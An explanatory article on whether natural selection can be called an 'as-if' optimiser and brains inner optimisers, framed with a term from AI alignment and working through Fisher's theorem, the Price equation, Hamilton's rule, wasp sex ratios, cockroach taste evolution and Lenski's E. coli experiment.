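# Evolution as an as-if optimiser, and brains as inner optimisers

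## Natural selection, optimisers and the two-level picture

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common in a population because organisms with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea jointly in 1858, and Darwin developed it in *On the Origin of Species* the following year. Although the process has no mind, biologists often describe it as if it were maximising something. So do researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them.

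Selection has also produced brains, which learn and choose within a single lifetime. This gives a two-level picture, in which a slow process shapes animals over generations and a faster one runs inside each animal. People disagree about whether either process should be called optimisation, and much of the disagreement is about what a few basic terms mean.

### Selection and fitness

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour; the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring tend to be alike in how much they contribute to future generations.

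The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples, in which wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more cubs, which also have long legs. Suppose that one wolf in a hundred has long legs, that cubs always take after their parents, and that a long-legged wolf leaves twice as many surviving cubs as a short-legged one. The ratio of long-legged to short-legged wolves then doubles every generation, starting from 1 to 99. Long-legged wolves make up about 56 per cent of the population after seven generations and about 91 per cent after ten. This can happen without any wolf wanting it and without anything measuring legs.

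Lewontin's conditions are a good guide to when a population will evolve by natural selection, though philosophers have found exceptions. Some populations meet the conditions but don't change, because selection holds several types in balance. Others change even though every type leaves the same number of offspring, because one type breeds twice as fast.

Fitness is an organism's or a type's expected contribution of offspring to the next generation. A long-legged wolf can have high fitness even if it dies in a rockfall before breeding. Defining fitness as expected offspring answers the old objection that "fitter organisms leave more offspring" is true by definition and explains nothing. The objection would hold if fitness were simply the number of offspring an organism leaves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, philosophers of biology widely agree that fitness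 is instead a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that may never break.

Organisms with the same average number of offspring can leave very different numbers of descendants. In an example from the same entry, one organism has two offspring every year, while another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two, but after ten generations the steady one has 1,024 descendants and the variable one has 243 (the entry prints 512 for the first, which is one doubling short). The simple definition is good enough for most purposes, but anyone who says that selection maximises fitness needs to specify which measure of fitness they mean.

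### Objectives, optimisers and "as if"

An objective is the quantity an optimiser uses to rank its options. For a car's route planner, it might be travel time. The planner is an optimiser because it generates possible routes, estimates the time for each and picks the fastest.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "optimiser" in the narrow sense, to mean a system that searches among options for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on the system's internal workings, regardless of how good its results are. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search.

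Natural selection fits this definition badly, because no part of the process represents fitness or evaluates variants against it. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes produce new variants, which looks something like a search, but the proportions of those variants change because some wolves starve and others breed. Hubinger and colleagues nonetheless present evolution as an optimiser that produced other optimisers, namely brains. In a footnote they call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and say that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

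Evolution is often called an as-if, or fictive, optimiser. This means that one can predict its results by supposing that it maximises something, although nothing in it represents or pursues that goal. Biologists describe organisms in the same way. For example, they find it convenient to treat a cactus's spines as a strategy for keeping herbivores off, although the cactus has no plans.

Such a description is justified only to the extent that it predicts. The neuroscientist Romain Brette gives an example in the blog series *What is computational neuroscience?* The squid's giant nerve fibre triggers the animal's escape, so a faster signal plausibly improves its chance of survival. In 1975 the physiologist Alan Hodgkin assumed that the fibre's structure maximises speed, and set out to predict from this how densely sodium channels, the pores that carry the signal, should be packed. If the measured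 density is far from the predicted one, the as-if description is wrong for that fibre, and evolution has no hidden intention that could justify it instead.

Brette finds the same reasoning much less convincing for whole organisms. If the criterion is just survival and reproduction, it applies equally to nematodes and people, so it cannot explain why people speak and nematodes do not.

### Darwin's defence of the metaphor

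The worry that "selection" implies a selector is older than the *Origin*. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection* traces it to 1857, when the American botanist Asa Gray objected that Darwin was using the term as if it named an agent. Darwin replied that he used it much as geologists use "denudation" for the wearing away of land. He wrote that without some shorthand he would have to explain every time that slight useful variations tend to be preserved in the struggle for life and to be inherited.

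Darwin had taken the word "selection" from pigeon fanciers and cattle breeders, and was surprised that his publisher did not know it. Other readers found it ambiguous. Henry Holland complained that the book's wording could suggest a necessity, an accident, an instinct or an act of will. By 1860 Darwin was conceding to the geologist Charles Lyell that "natural selection" was probably a "bad term", but he thought that changing it would only add to the confusion. He considered "natural preservation", but saw that it would lose the link between what breeders do and what happens in the wild. He did insist that the second French edition use *sélection* in place of the first edition's *élection*, which he thought really did imply deliberate choice.

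Darwin publicly defended the term "natural selection" in the third English edition of the *Origin* (1861), whose text Darwin Online shows beside the later versions. He admitted that, taken literally, it was a "misnomer" (a "false term" from 1869). But chemists spoke of the "elective affinities" of the elements, although an acid does not elect the base it combines with, and nobody objected when an author wrote that gravity ruled the planets. He called such expressions "almost necessary for brevity". By Nature he meant "only the aggregate action and product of many natural laws".

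This defence of the word "selection" is sound, because Darwin could always replace the word with a longer, literal description. It gives less support to the stronger claim that selection *maximises* something. An astronomer who says that gravity rules the planets can also calculate their orbits, but the claim that selection increases some particular quantity needs a separate argument.

### The taste for sugar

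The taste for sweetness illustrates the two levels. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025) notes that most newborn mammals, including human babies, like sweet things before they have had much chance to learn about food. *Determinants of Sweetness Preference* (2020) repeats the common hypothesis that this liking exists because sweetness marks energy-rich food. If so, sweetness is a proxy that correlated with reproductive success in past conditions and that animals now seek for its own sake.

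The liking for sweetness is inherited, and it varies between lineages. Cats are indifferent to sugar, and *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) attributed this to a broken receptor gene. *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss* (2022) counted 11 separate losses of the sweet receptor among carnivores. Birds lost the gene early in their history, but hummingbirds and songbirds later regained the ability to taste sweetness through mutations in a different receptor, according to *Evolution of Sensory Receptors* (2024).

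German cockroaches evolved an aversion to glucose within a few years. In the early 1980s pest controllers began using baits that mixed insecticide with corn syrup, which contains glucose. The baits soon began to fail, and in 1989 researchers collected a population in Florida that refused glucose. *Changes in the Peripheral Chemosensory System Drive Adaptive Shifts in Food Preferences* (Wada-Katsumata, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) describes the mechanism. In an ordinary cockroach, glucose stimulates the taste cells that respond to sweet substances. In a glucose-averse one, it also stimulates the cells that respond to bitter substances such as caffeine, and the insect stops eating. A single major gene controls the difference.

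Glucose does not harm these cockroaches, since injecting it into their bodies had no ill effect. The aversion helps them only where there is poison. Elsewhere it makes them reject good food, and in mixed colonies fed a diet containing glucose, the proportion of ordinary cockroaches rose over 12 months.

This process had no foresight. Male cockroaches court females with a sugary secretion, and the female's saliva quickly breaks its sugars down into glucose. *Rapid evolution of an adaptive taste polymorphism disrupts courtship behavior* (Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and colleagues, 2022) found that glucose-averse females often reject the male as a result, so the aversion that saved them from the bait also interfered with their mating. A partial fix then evolved, again without foresight. *Gustatory polymorphism mediates a new adaptive courtship strategy* (Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and Schal, 2023) showed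 that glucose-averse males make a secretion that breaks down more slowly, and begin copulation sooner, before the female leaves.

Individual cockroaches also learn to approach or avoid smells depending on the tastes that came with them. In *Olfactory Learning Supports an Adaptive Sugar-Aversion Gustatory Phenotype in the German Cockroach*, Wada-Katsumata and Schal (2021) let groups of males visit feeding tubes that smelled of vanilla or chocolate and held either a sugar solution or caffeine. A day later they offered each male a choice between the two smells. Before training, ordinary and glucose-averse males had responded to the smells in the same way. After training with glucose, ordinary males went to the smell paired with it more often than before, and glucose-averse males learned to avoid that smell. When one smell had come with glucose and the other with caffeine, the share of glucose-averse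 males that approached either smell fell from 90 per cent to around 40 per cent after three sessions.

The smell, the sugar and its food value were the same for both strains, but the strains learned opposite lessons. The inherited taste determined the direction of learning, and offspring played no part in it. The experiment separates the two levels unusually cleanly, but it used only males and trained them in groups, so it cannot show how any one insect learned.

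Mice can learn a brief preference from sweet taste alone, without calories. Tanaka and Tanabe (2025), in *Voluntary intake of non-caloric sweetener drives conditioned bottle-position preference in mice*, gave 11 mice saccharin, a calorie-free sweetener, for one night on the side of the cage where they usually drank less. The next night both bottles held plain water, and the mice still favoured the side where the saccharin had been. By the night after that, the preference had gone.

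Mice that lack sweet receptors still come to prefer sugar, because sensors in the gut send their own signal to the brain, as *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (2022) explains. Given sugar and an equally sweet calorie-free solution, ordinary mice come to prefer the sugar within 48 hours. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* (2021) adds that when researchers silenced the nerve pathway from the gut, mice did not develop this learned preference but kept their inborn attraction to sweetness. The gut sensors also respond to a sugar-like compound that the body cannot metabolise, so they do not measure energy directly. Their signal is a better proxy than sweetness, but still only an indirect measure of how many offspring an animal will have.

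### How the two levels differ

The most obvious difference between selection and learning is speed. The glucose-averse laboratory strain went through about 150 generations between 1989 and 2020, or one every two and a half months, while a cockroach needs an hour to learn that a smell goes with a sugar it likes. Selection can produce quick results when the right variant is already present, and five days of bait are enough to change the make-up of a mixed colony. But the bait does this by killing ordinary cockroaches, none of which comes to find glucose bitter.

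The levels also differ in how much information each step receives. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on such two-level systems, compares selection to running a business when the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. That feedback is one bit for millions or billions of decisions, and it doesn't show which ones mattered. A count of offspring carries somewhat more than one bit, but it too arrives at most a few times in a life and combines the effects of everything the animal did. A learning cockroach, by contrast, gets a separate result from every tube it tastes.

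Evolution and learning also differ in what survives an animal's death. The genes in its body cells are lost, but copies in the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, can be passed on indefinitely. What a cockroach learns about vanilla fades within a few days, and anything it still remembers is lost when it dies. The gene that makes glucose taste bitter is passed on, so each new cockroach starts life with that taste but has no knowledge of vanilla. People and some other animals can pass on part of what they learn, but they do so by teaching or imitation rather than through their genes.

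According to the essay, this creates a trade-off. Natural selection is slow and wasteful, but it acts directly on survival and reproduction. Learning is fast but can be misguided, because it depends on signals such as taste. If those signals mislead an animal badly enough, its lineage shrinks, which is the only correction natural selection provides.

We can ask in what sense evolution optimises, and in what sense the organisms it produces do. According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a 2018 book by the philosopher Samir Okasha, Okasha similarly separates treating evolved organisms as agents from treating selection itself as one, and thinks the latter is much more likely to mislead. Organisms also differ among themselves. A cactus only behaves as if it had a strategy, whereas an animal with a brain may really compare options and pick the one that scores best on some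 criterion, in which case it matters what that criterion is.

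## The case for treating selection as an optimiser

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher argued that natural selection increases fitness. The biologists William Hamilton, Alan Grafen, Andy Gardner and Stuart West later extended his argument. In their view, selection leads organisms to look as if they were designed to maximise their fitness or, where relatives interact, their inclusive fitness. None of them thinks that the process has a goal.

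In *The purpose of adaptation*, Gardner (2017) separates a weak version of this view from a strong one. On the weak version, selection gives organisms an apparent purpose, while mutation and chance often make them worse at achieving it. On the strong version, organisms are entirely optimal, which is plainly false. Gardner believes the weak version but defends the strong one as a research method. A biologist works out what a perfectly adapted animal would do and compares this with real animals. A large mismatch usually means the model leaves out something important about the animal's biology. The method works only if the biologist knows which quantity the perfect animal would maximise.

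### The Price equation

The modern argument starts from an equation George Price published in the early 1970s. For each parent *i* in a population, let *q*ᵢ be its share of the population and *q*ᵢ′ the share of the next generation that descends from it. In a sexual species, each parent gets credit for its genetic share of each offspring. The parent's relative fitness is *w*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ′/*q*ᵢ, so a parent with twice the average number of offspring has a relative fitness of 2, and the average over all parents is 1.

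Now take any measurable trait, such as leg length. Let *z*ᵢ be its value in parent *i*, and *z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ its average value in that parent's offspring. The population average is Σ*q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ among the parents and Σ*q*ᵢ′(*z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ) among the offspring. Replacing *q*ᵢ′ with *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ and subtracting the first average from the second gives the change:

Δ(average *z*) = Σ*q*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − 1)*z*ᵢ + Σ*q*ᵢ*w*ᵢΔ*z*ᵢ

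Because relative fitness averages 1, the first sum is the covariance between fitness and the trait. The second is the average of *w*Δ*z*. The Price equation is therefore:

Δ(average *z*) = cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The covariance term is the change due to selection. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term is the change due to transmission, which arises when offspring differ from their parents. For the long-legged wolves, whose cubs always take after them, the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the whole change.

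The derivation is only bookkeeping, so it applies to anything with parents and offspring, and Gardner (2015) points out in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* that it has uses outside biology. For the same reason, it cannot predict which animals will be fit and needs their fitnesses as inputs.

To isolate *natural* selection, Gardner replaces the trait with its heritable part, *g*, which is the sum of the average effects of the genes an individual carries. The change due to natural selection is then:

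cov(*w*, *g*) = β(*w*, *g*) × var(*g*)

Here var(*g*) is the heritable variance in the trait, and β(*w*, *g*) is the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from *g*. The equation combines Lewontin's three conditions, because natural selection changes the average only if individuals differ in the trait, the differences are heritable, and they correlate with fitness.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

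Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection covers the case where the trait is fitness itself. Each individual's fitness is the sum of a heritable part and a remainder, *w* = *g* + *e*. Since *g* is the best straight-line prediction of fitness from genes, the remainder is uncorrelated with it, and the slope β(*w*, *g*) is 1. The change in average fitness due to natural selection is therefore var(*g*), the heritable variance in fitness. Because a variance cannot be negative, selection itself never lowers average fitness.

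This version uses relative fitness. *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen, 2018) gives the version for fitness measured as number of offspring, which divides the variance by mean fitness.

Suppose two types of bacteria reproduce by copying themselves, so all differences between them are heritable. Type A leaves 1.2 offspring on average and type B leaves 1.0, and each makes up half of the population. Mean fitness is 1.100. Each type's fitness differs from the mean by 0.1, so the variance is 0.1² = 0.01. In the next generation, type A's share is 0.5 × 1.2/1.1, or 54.5 per cent, and mean fitness is 1.109. The rise of 0.0091 equals the variance divided by the mean, 0.01/1.1. After 20 generations, type A makes up 97 per cent of the population and mean fitness is 1.195. Little variance remains, so the rise per generation has dropped below 0.001.

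Selection causes the whole change in this example, but in most populations other things change mean fitness too. In 1972 Price showed that Fisher's theorem describes only the part of the change that selection causes. Fisher had put the rest under the heading "deterioration of the environment". Before Price, biologists had thought for decades that the theorem implied that mean fitness always rises. When simple models showed that it can fall, many of them concluded that Fisher was wrong and that the idea of fitness maximisation was naive.

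Grafen illustrates the difference with a gene that comes in two versions. Individuals with two copies of the first version leave 1.2 offspring, those with one copy of each leave 1.0, and those with two copies of the second leave 0.9. The three kinds start at 20, 40 and 40 per cent of the population. Mean fitness rises in the first generation by 0.0074 if they mate at random and by 0.0220 if each individual fertilises itself. Each kind of individual leaves the same number of offspring under both mating systems, so selection is equally strong, and by Fisher's measure it contributes 0.0114 in both. The rest of the change comes from how mating sorts the two versions into pairs, which subtracts 0.0041 under random mating and adds 0.0106 under self-fertilisation.

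Mean fitness can also fall because of changes that selection itself causes. Grafen's example is the hawk-dove game, in which hawks fight over food while doves share it with each other and give way to hawks. With Grafen's payoffs, an animal in a population of doves leaves 6.25 offspring, and a single hawk among them leaves 7.5. Hawks therefore spread until they make up half the population, by which point every animal leaves only 5.625. (These are numbers before crowding limits the population.) In each generation along the way, selection's direct effect on fitness is positive, but each animal also faces more hawks than its parents did, which lowers fitness by more than selection raises it.

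Gardner discusses a similar case, in which selfish individuals spread and leave everyone worse off. We can predict this outcome by asking what benefits each individual, but we would predict the opposite if we expected evolution to raise the population's average fitness. On Gardner's reading, the models that seemed to refute Fisher actually refuted the idea that adaptations exist for the good of the species.

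On this modern reading, the theorem holds in a narrower form. Selection always pushes towards higher fitness under current conditions, but those conditions may change, partly because of selection itself. Grafen claims only that selection is an improving process, and leaves the stronger idea of fitness maximisation for another discussion.

### The individual as a maximising agent

The step from improvement to maximisation is the subject of Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project, which goes back to at least 1999. Population geneticists describe how gene frequencies change. Students of animal behaviour more often ask which of the available options would be best for an animal. Grafen proved four links between these two ways of talking:

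- If every individual already does the best thing available to it, selection changes no gene frequencies, and no available variant could spread.
- If all individuals fall equally short of the best, selection again changes nothing for the moment, but a better variant would spread if it appeared.
- If some individuals do better than others, the expected change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with how well its carriers do.
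- If selection changes no gene frequencies and no available variant could spread, every individual is already doing the best thing available.

The last link is from a population at equilibrium to individuals that look like good decision-makers. Levin and Grafen (2019) write in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* that organisms at equilibrium should resemble rational actors choosing the option that scores highest on some quantity. This is the analogy of the individual as a maximising agent. The four links don't guarantee that a real population will reach such an equilibrium, or that the best variant will ever arise.

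The analogy also requires defining fitness, the quantity being maximised, which is harder when animals live for several years. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* (Crewe, Gratwick and Grafen, 2017) bases its definition on reproductive value, the share of a distant future gene pool that will trace back to an individual of a given kind. Take a ten-year-old animal with three offspring and a 90 per cent chance of surviving the year. Its score is 0.9 times the reproductive value of an eleven-year-old, plus 1.5 times that of a newborn, because each offspring is split equally between its two parents. Its fitness is the proportion by which this score exceeds the usual value for a ten-year-old. An animal that does as well as expected has a fitness of 0, and one that does twice as well has a fitness of 1.

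With this definition, Crewe and colleagues proved that selection acts only through average fitness over all uncertainties, even when the environment and the mix of ages keep fluctuating. The plain average works because an offspring's value depends on the state of the environment and the population. The drawback of this generality is that the model cannot project a population's genetic make-up many generations ahead.

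Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, defends talk of agents on practical grounds. Biologists sometimes treat the size of a rabbit population as a complex number, and nobody objects that real populations have no imaginary part. People are also good at solving problems about agents with goals, and often notice things they would miss in equations about genes. Gardner was replying to Okasha, who warns that Fisher's theorem gives no firm reason to expect perfect adaptation. Gardner agrees, but values the theorem because it identifies the individual as the agent and fitness as its goal.

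Gardner derives a matching result for when one may treat a group as an agent. Groups should appear designed to maximise their own fitness only if there is almost no selection within them, as when all the members are clones. A pack of unrelated wolves does not meet this condition, but the cells of an animal's body come close. One can therefore describe a white blood cell that swallows a bacterium either as pursuing its own inclusive fitness or as part of the body's defence.

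This is a good defence of the as-if description, but it does not make selection an optimiser in the narrow sense.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

An individual's own offspring are the wrong thing to count when relatives affect one another. A gene for helping can go along with high fitness even though helping is costly, because its carriers tend to have relatives who carry the gene too and help them. Gardner separates the two effects by splitting the slope in the Price equation:

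β(*w*, *g*) = −*C* + *rB*

*C* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, measures how strongly the helper's genes predict the recipient's. It is 1 for clones, ½ for full siblings, ⅛ for cousins and 0 for a random member of the population. The gene for helping spreads if *rB* > *C*, which is Hamilton's rule. If an animal gives up two offspring to help a full sister, the gene therefore spreads only if she has more than four extra offspring as a result.

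Hamilton published the rule in 1964 together with a new way of counting offspring. One can credit the offspring that result from help to the individual that receives it or, weighted by relatedness, to the individual that gives it. Both methods give the same total across the population, but only the second yields a quantity that depends on the individual's own behaviour. Hamilton called this quantity inclusive fitness. To calculate it, one takes the individual's number of offspring, removes the effects of help or harm from its neighbours, and adds its effects on their offspring, each multiplied by relatedness.

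Levin and Grafen concede that counting offspring predicts gene frequencies correctly in more models than inclusive fitness does. But they argue that offspring number cannot serve as an organism's apparent goal when it depends on the genes of the organism's partners, which the organism cannot change. Inclusive fitness is also easier to test, because a field biologist doesn't need to know the genes behind a behaviour, only how it affects the numbers of offspring and how closely the animals are related, which a family tree usually shows.

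The simple rule assumes that effects add up. If two hunters together catch more than twice what one catches alone, it is unclear how much of the surplus to credit to each, and inclusive fitness becomes hard to define. Levin and Grafen accept the philosopher Jonathan Birch's compromise that the critics are right about fully general models, but inclusive fitness is still useful for organising the study of social behaviour.

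### The dispute over folk inclusive fitness

The biologists Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions have argued since 2019 that Hamilton's measure removes too much, and have proposed a replacement they call "folk inclusive fitness". It counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those it could not have had without help, and adds the individual's effects on its relatives. Wild and West reject both the criticism and the replacement in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (2026).

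One disputed case is a species that breeds in pairs, in which only one partner can reproduce and needs the other's help. The first partner chooses whether to breed or help, and the second has to take the remaining role. According to Fromhage and Jennions, inclusive fitness gives an absurd answer here. If the first partner breeds, its two offspring don't count because they depended on help, so its score is zero. If it helps, it gets credit for two related offspring. Inclusive fitness therefore implies that it should choose to help.

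Wild and West reply that Hamilton's method removes only the ways an individual's neighbours differ from the average. The population's usual level of help stays in the calculation as part of the environment. An individual that switches from breeding to helping then loses two offspring and gains 2*r*, which is a net loss unless the partners are clones. Inclusive fitness therefore predicts that the first partner will breed.

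Wild and West give the same answer about termites. Fromhage and colleagues had argued that a queen who cannot reproduce without her workers would have an inclusive fitness of zero, so no termite should evolve to become a queen. By Wild and West's calculation, a queen who swapped places with a worker would lose all her offspring and gain only a fraction *r* of that number.

They then turn to the replacement. To be something that selection maximises, they write, a quantity must meet two conditions:

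- the individual must have full control over it;
- selection must favour genes that increase it.

In their view, folk inclusive fitness fails both. An individual does not control the unusual help it receives. The measure can also get the direction of selection wrong, because it credits the same offspring to both the giver and the receiver of help. Suppose a gene makes each carrier give up two offspring so that its full siblings can have three more in total. On average, a carrier gains 1.5 offspring through help from siblings with the same gene and gives up two, a net loss of 0.5, so the gene declines. Folk inclusive fitness adds another 1.5 for the help the carrier gave, giving a net gain of 1.

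Fromhage and Jennions knew about the double counting and address it by comparing an individual's score with the score it would have had if it alone had acted differently. Wild and West work through an example and find that this gives Hamilton's answer. At least when effects simply add together, the help an animal receives is the same whichever option it picks, so including it cannot change which option comes out best. The two measures disagree when one compares *different* animals, because those with a gene for helping also tend to have helpful relatives.

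Wild and West therefore have the stronger argument about which quantity tracks selection across a population. Their case against using folk inclusive fitness to guide a single animal's choice is weaker, because the corrected version leads to the same choice. They say both approaches assume that selection is weak and that the effects of genes are additive.

### Sex ratios in wasps

Hamilton's 1967 predictions about sex ratios are among the most precise that the as-if assumption has produced. They also show why the average social environment can't be left out of the analysis, since the value of a son depends on how many rivals he will have.

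In some parasitic wasps, several mothers can lay their eggs in one place. Their offspring mate there, and the mated daughters fly off to lay elsewhere. Brothers compete with one another for mates, which biologists call local mate competition. A mother who lays alone needs only enough sons to fertilise her daughters, because any more would take matings from their brothers. When more mothers lay there, her sons compete increasingly with other females' sons, so extra sons give her more grandchildren.

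Suppose that *n* mothers lay the same number of eggs, one of them makes a fraction *s* of hers male, and the others make a fraction *t* male. Per egg, her genetic return through daughters is 1 − *s*. Her return through sons is their share of the matings multiplied by the number of females available:

[*s*/(*s* + (*n* − 1)*t*)] × [(1 − *s*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *t*)]

The stable ratio is the one from which no mother can gain by departing when all the others use it. Setting the slope of her total return to zero at *s* = *t* gives:

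*s* = (*n* − 1)/2*n*

The formula gives zero for one mother (in practice, the fewest sons needed), a quarter for two, three eighths for four, and almost half for a large number.

For example, if two mothers lay 20 eggs each, each should produce five sons. Suppose a mother scores one point for every daughter and one for every female her sons fertilise. If both mothers have five sons and 15 daughters, each scores 30, because each mother's sons get half of the 30 matings. If one mother switches to four or six sons while the other keeps to five, her score falls to about 29.8, and if she switches to ten, it falls to 26.7. Both mothers would score 38 if they had only one son each and those two could fertilise all the females. Selection for the good of the group would produce that arrangement, but either mother could gain by having more sons, so the theory of the maximising individual predicts more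 than one each.

Wasps suit this test because a mother controls the sex of each egg by fertilising it to produce a daughter or leaving it unfertilised to produce a son. In *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae, lone mothers produce mostly daughters, and the proportion of sons rises as more mothers share a patch. John Werren tested a more specific prediction in 1980. If a second female lays only a few eggs in a pupa that another has already used, most of them should be male, because her sons can mate with the first female's many daughters. He found that second females did shift towards sons as predicted.

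Allen Herre reported in 1985 that fig wasps in Panama also produce a larger proportion of sons when more mothers enter the same fig. When the number of mothers was the same, species that inbreed more produced a smaller proportion of sons. The simple formula does not predict this difference, but a later version for insects with the wasps' genetic system does. Inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters than to her sons, which lowers the best proportion of sons when two mothers share a fig from 25 per cent to about 21.

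These results are strong evidence for the method, because biologists derived the curve from an assumed goal and the wasps then followed its general shape. But a wasp doesn't need to represent that goal, because it can respond to cues such as eggs already in the host.

### Lenski's bacteria

The wasps are a product of past selection, but researchers can also watch selection happen in laboratory bacteria. Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* gives the history of one such experiment, which Richard Lenski began on 24 February 1988 with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in flasks of glucose solution. Apart from some pauses, researchers have moved 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask every day, and the cells double nearly seven times before the next transfer. The team freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them, so evolved bacteria can compete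 directly with their ancestors.

To measure fitness, the researchers put the evolved strain and its ancestor in one flask and compare their growth. They calculate relative fitness as the ratio of the two strains' growth on a logarithmic scale (Fink and Manhart 2026, *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*). A relative fitness of 1.7 means that the evolved strain doubles 6.8 times while the ancestor doubles four times.

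Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. The open question was whether it was approaching a ceiling. Lenski's group fitted two curves to the data from the first 50,000 generations. One is a hyperbola, *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431), where *t* is the number of generations, and it levels off at about 1.70. The other is a power law, *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950, which keeps slowing down but has no upper limit. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* gives their values:

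| Generations | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1.631 | 1.660 |
| 50,000 | 1.644 | 1.695 |
| 60,000 | 1.653 | 1.725 |

To tell them apart, the researchers made later generations compete against a strain from generation 40,000 instead of the original ancestor. These competitors were closely matched, so each contest could run for three days and reveal small differences. The gains fit the power law better, which means the bacteria were still improving after tens of thousands of generations in the same simple environment.

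The experiment has continued since then. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that it restarted at Michigan State University on 10 September 2025, at 82,000 generations, and that the team froze samples from generation 82,500 that November. Extending the power law to generation 82,500 gives a relative fitness of about 1.78, compared with 1.66 for the hyperbola, but these are extrapolations, not measurements.

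The pace of improvement depends heavily on the environment. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* describes bacteria whose fitness rose 56 per cent over 1,000 generations in which nitrogen limited their growth. Lenski's populations, whose growth is limited by carbon, needed at least 20,000 generations for a similar gain.

A relative fitness of 1.7 describes how the evolved bacteria perform in competition with their ancestor, and does not mean that they grow 70 per cent faster when each strain has its own flask. *The stagnation paradox* points out that, grown separately, the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor, though the cells are larger. Mean fitness also cannot rise in absolute terms under the daily routine, because each flask can support only so many cells and researchers discard 99 per cent of them. A cell that makes it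 into one flask therefore leaves, on average, about one descendant in the next. The bacteria have become much better at competing against their ancestors without leaving more descendants overall, which fits Fisher's division between selection and a worsening environment.

The choice of measure matters too. Fink and Manhart show that fitness per generation can rank mutants differently from fitness per growth cycle, because some mutants change how much their competitor grows. We therefore have to choose a timescale before we can say which of two bacteria selection would favour more strongly.

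The steady gains are still the most direct evidence that selection keeps improving organisms while conditions stay the same, but they do not show that it was moving towards a single best type. One of the 12 populations split into two lineages that have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. This surprised the researchers, who had expected one lineage to take over in such a simple environment.

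## The case that the optimiser is a fiction that breaks down

Many population geneticists doubt that natural selection generally maximises anything. They accept the modern form of Fisher's theorem but know of many models in which mean fitness falls. The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards wrote in 2007 that "hill-climbing metaphors are too crude" for the complexities of inheritance.

Ecologists, meanwhile, routinely use the assumption. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), quotes textbooks that say selection maximises fitness. He looked for a way to reconcile the two fields and concluded that theory alone supports no general version of the claim. Part of the difficulty is that biologists use "maximise" in four senses.

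### Four senses of maximisation

Two of the senses come from a picture that the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed in 1932. In its textbook form, each point in a landscape stands for a possible genetic make-up of a population, and its height is the population's mean fitness. Selection moves the population uphill until it reaches the nearest peak. One sense is a claim about where populations stop, and the other is a claim about which way they move. The remaining two senses are similar claims about individuals.

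| | At equilibrium | As a direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean fitness** | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum. | Selection reliably changes a population in ways that raise its mean fitness. |
| **Individual fitness** | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the fittest trait available to it. | Selection reliably moves a population towards a state in which every organism has the fittest trait available to it. |

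In a shorter companion article, *Fitness maximization*, Birch argues that none of the four claims entails any of the others. For example, a population's mean fitness might increase whenever it changes, yet settle below its maximum. Both claims about mean fitness are true in the simplest models, where one gene affects survival, mating is random and a type's fitness does not depend on how common it is. The proof requires all of these assumptions.

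### Cooperators and defectors

Suppose animals meet in random pairs, and each animal either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have three offspring each, and two defectors have one each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator has none and the defector has five. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

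Offspring behave like their parents, and cooperators start at 90 per cent of the population. A cooperator then has 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 offspring on average, and a defector has 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Mean fitness is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. To find the cooperators' share in the next generation, we multiply their current share by their fitness and divide by mean fitness, which gives 84 per cent. This rule is the replicator equation in its generation-by-generation form. Repeating the calculation gives:

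| Generation | Cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

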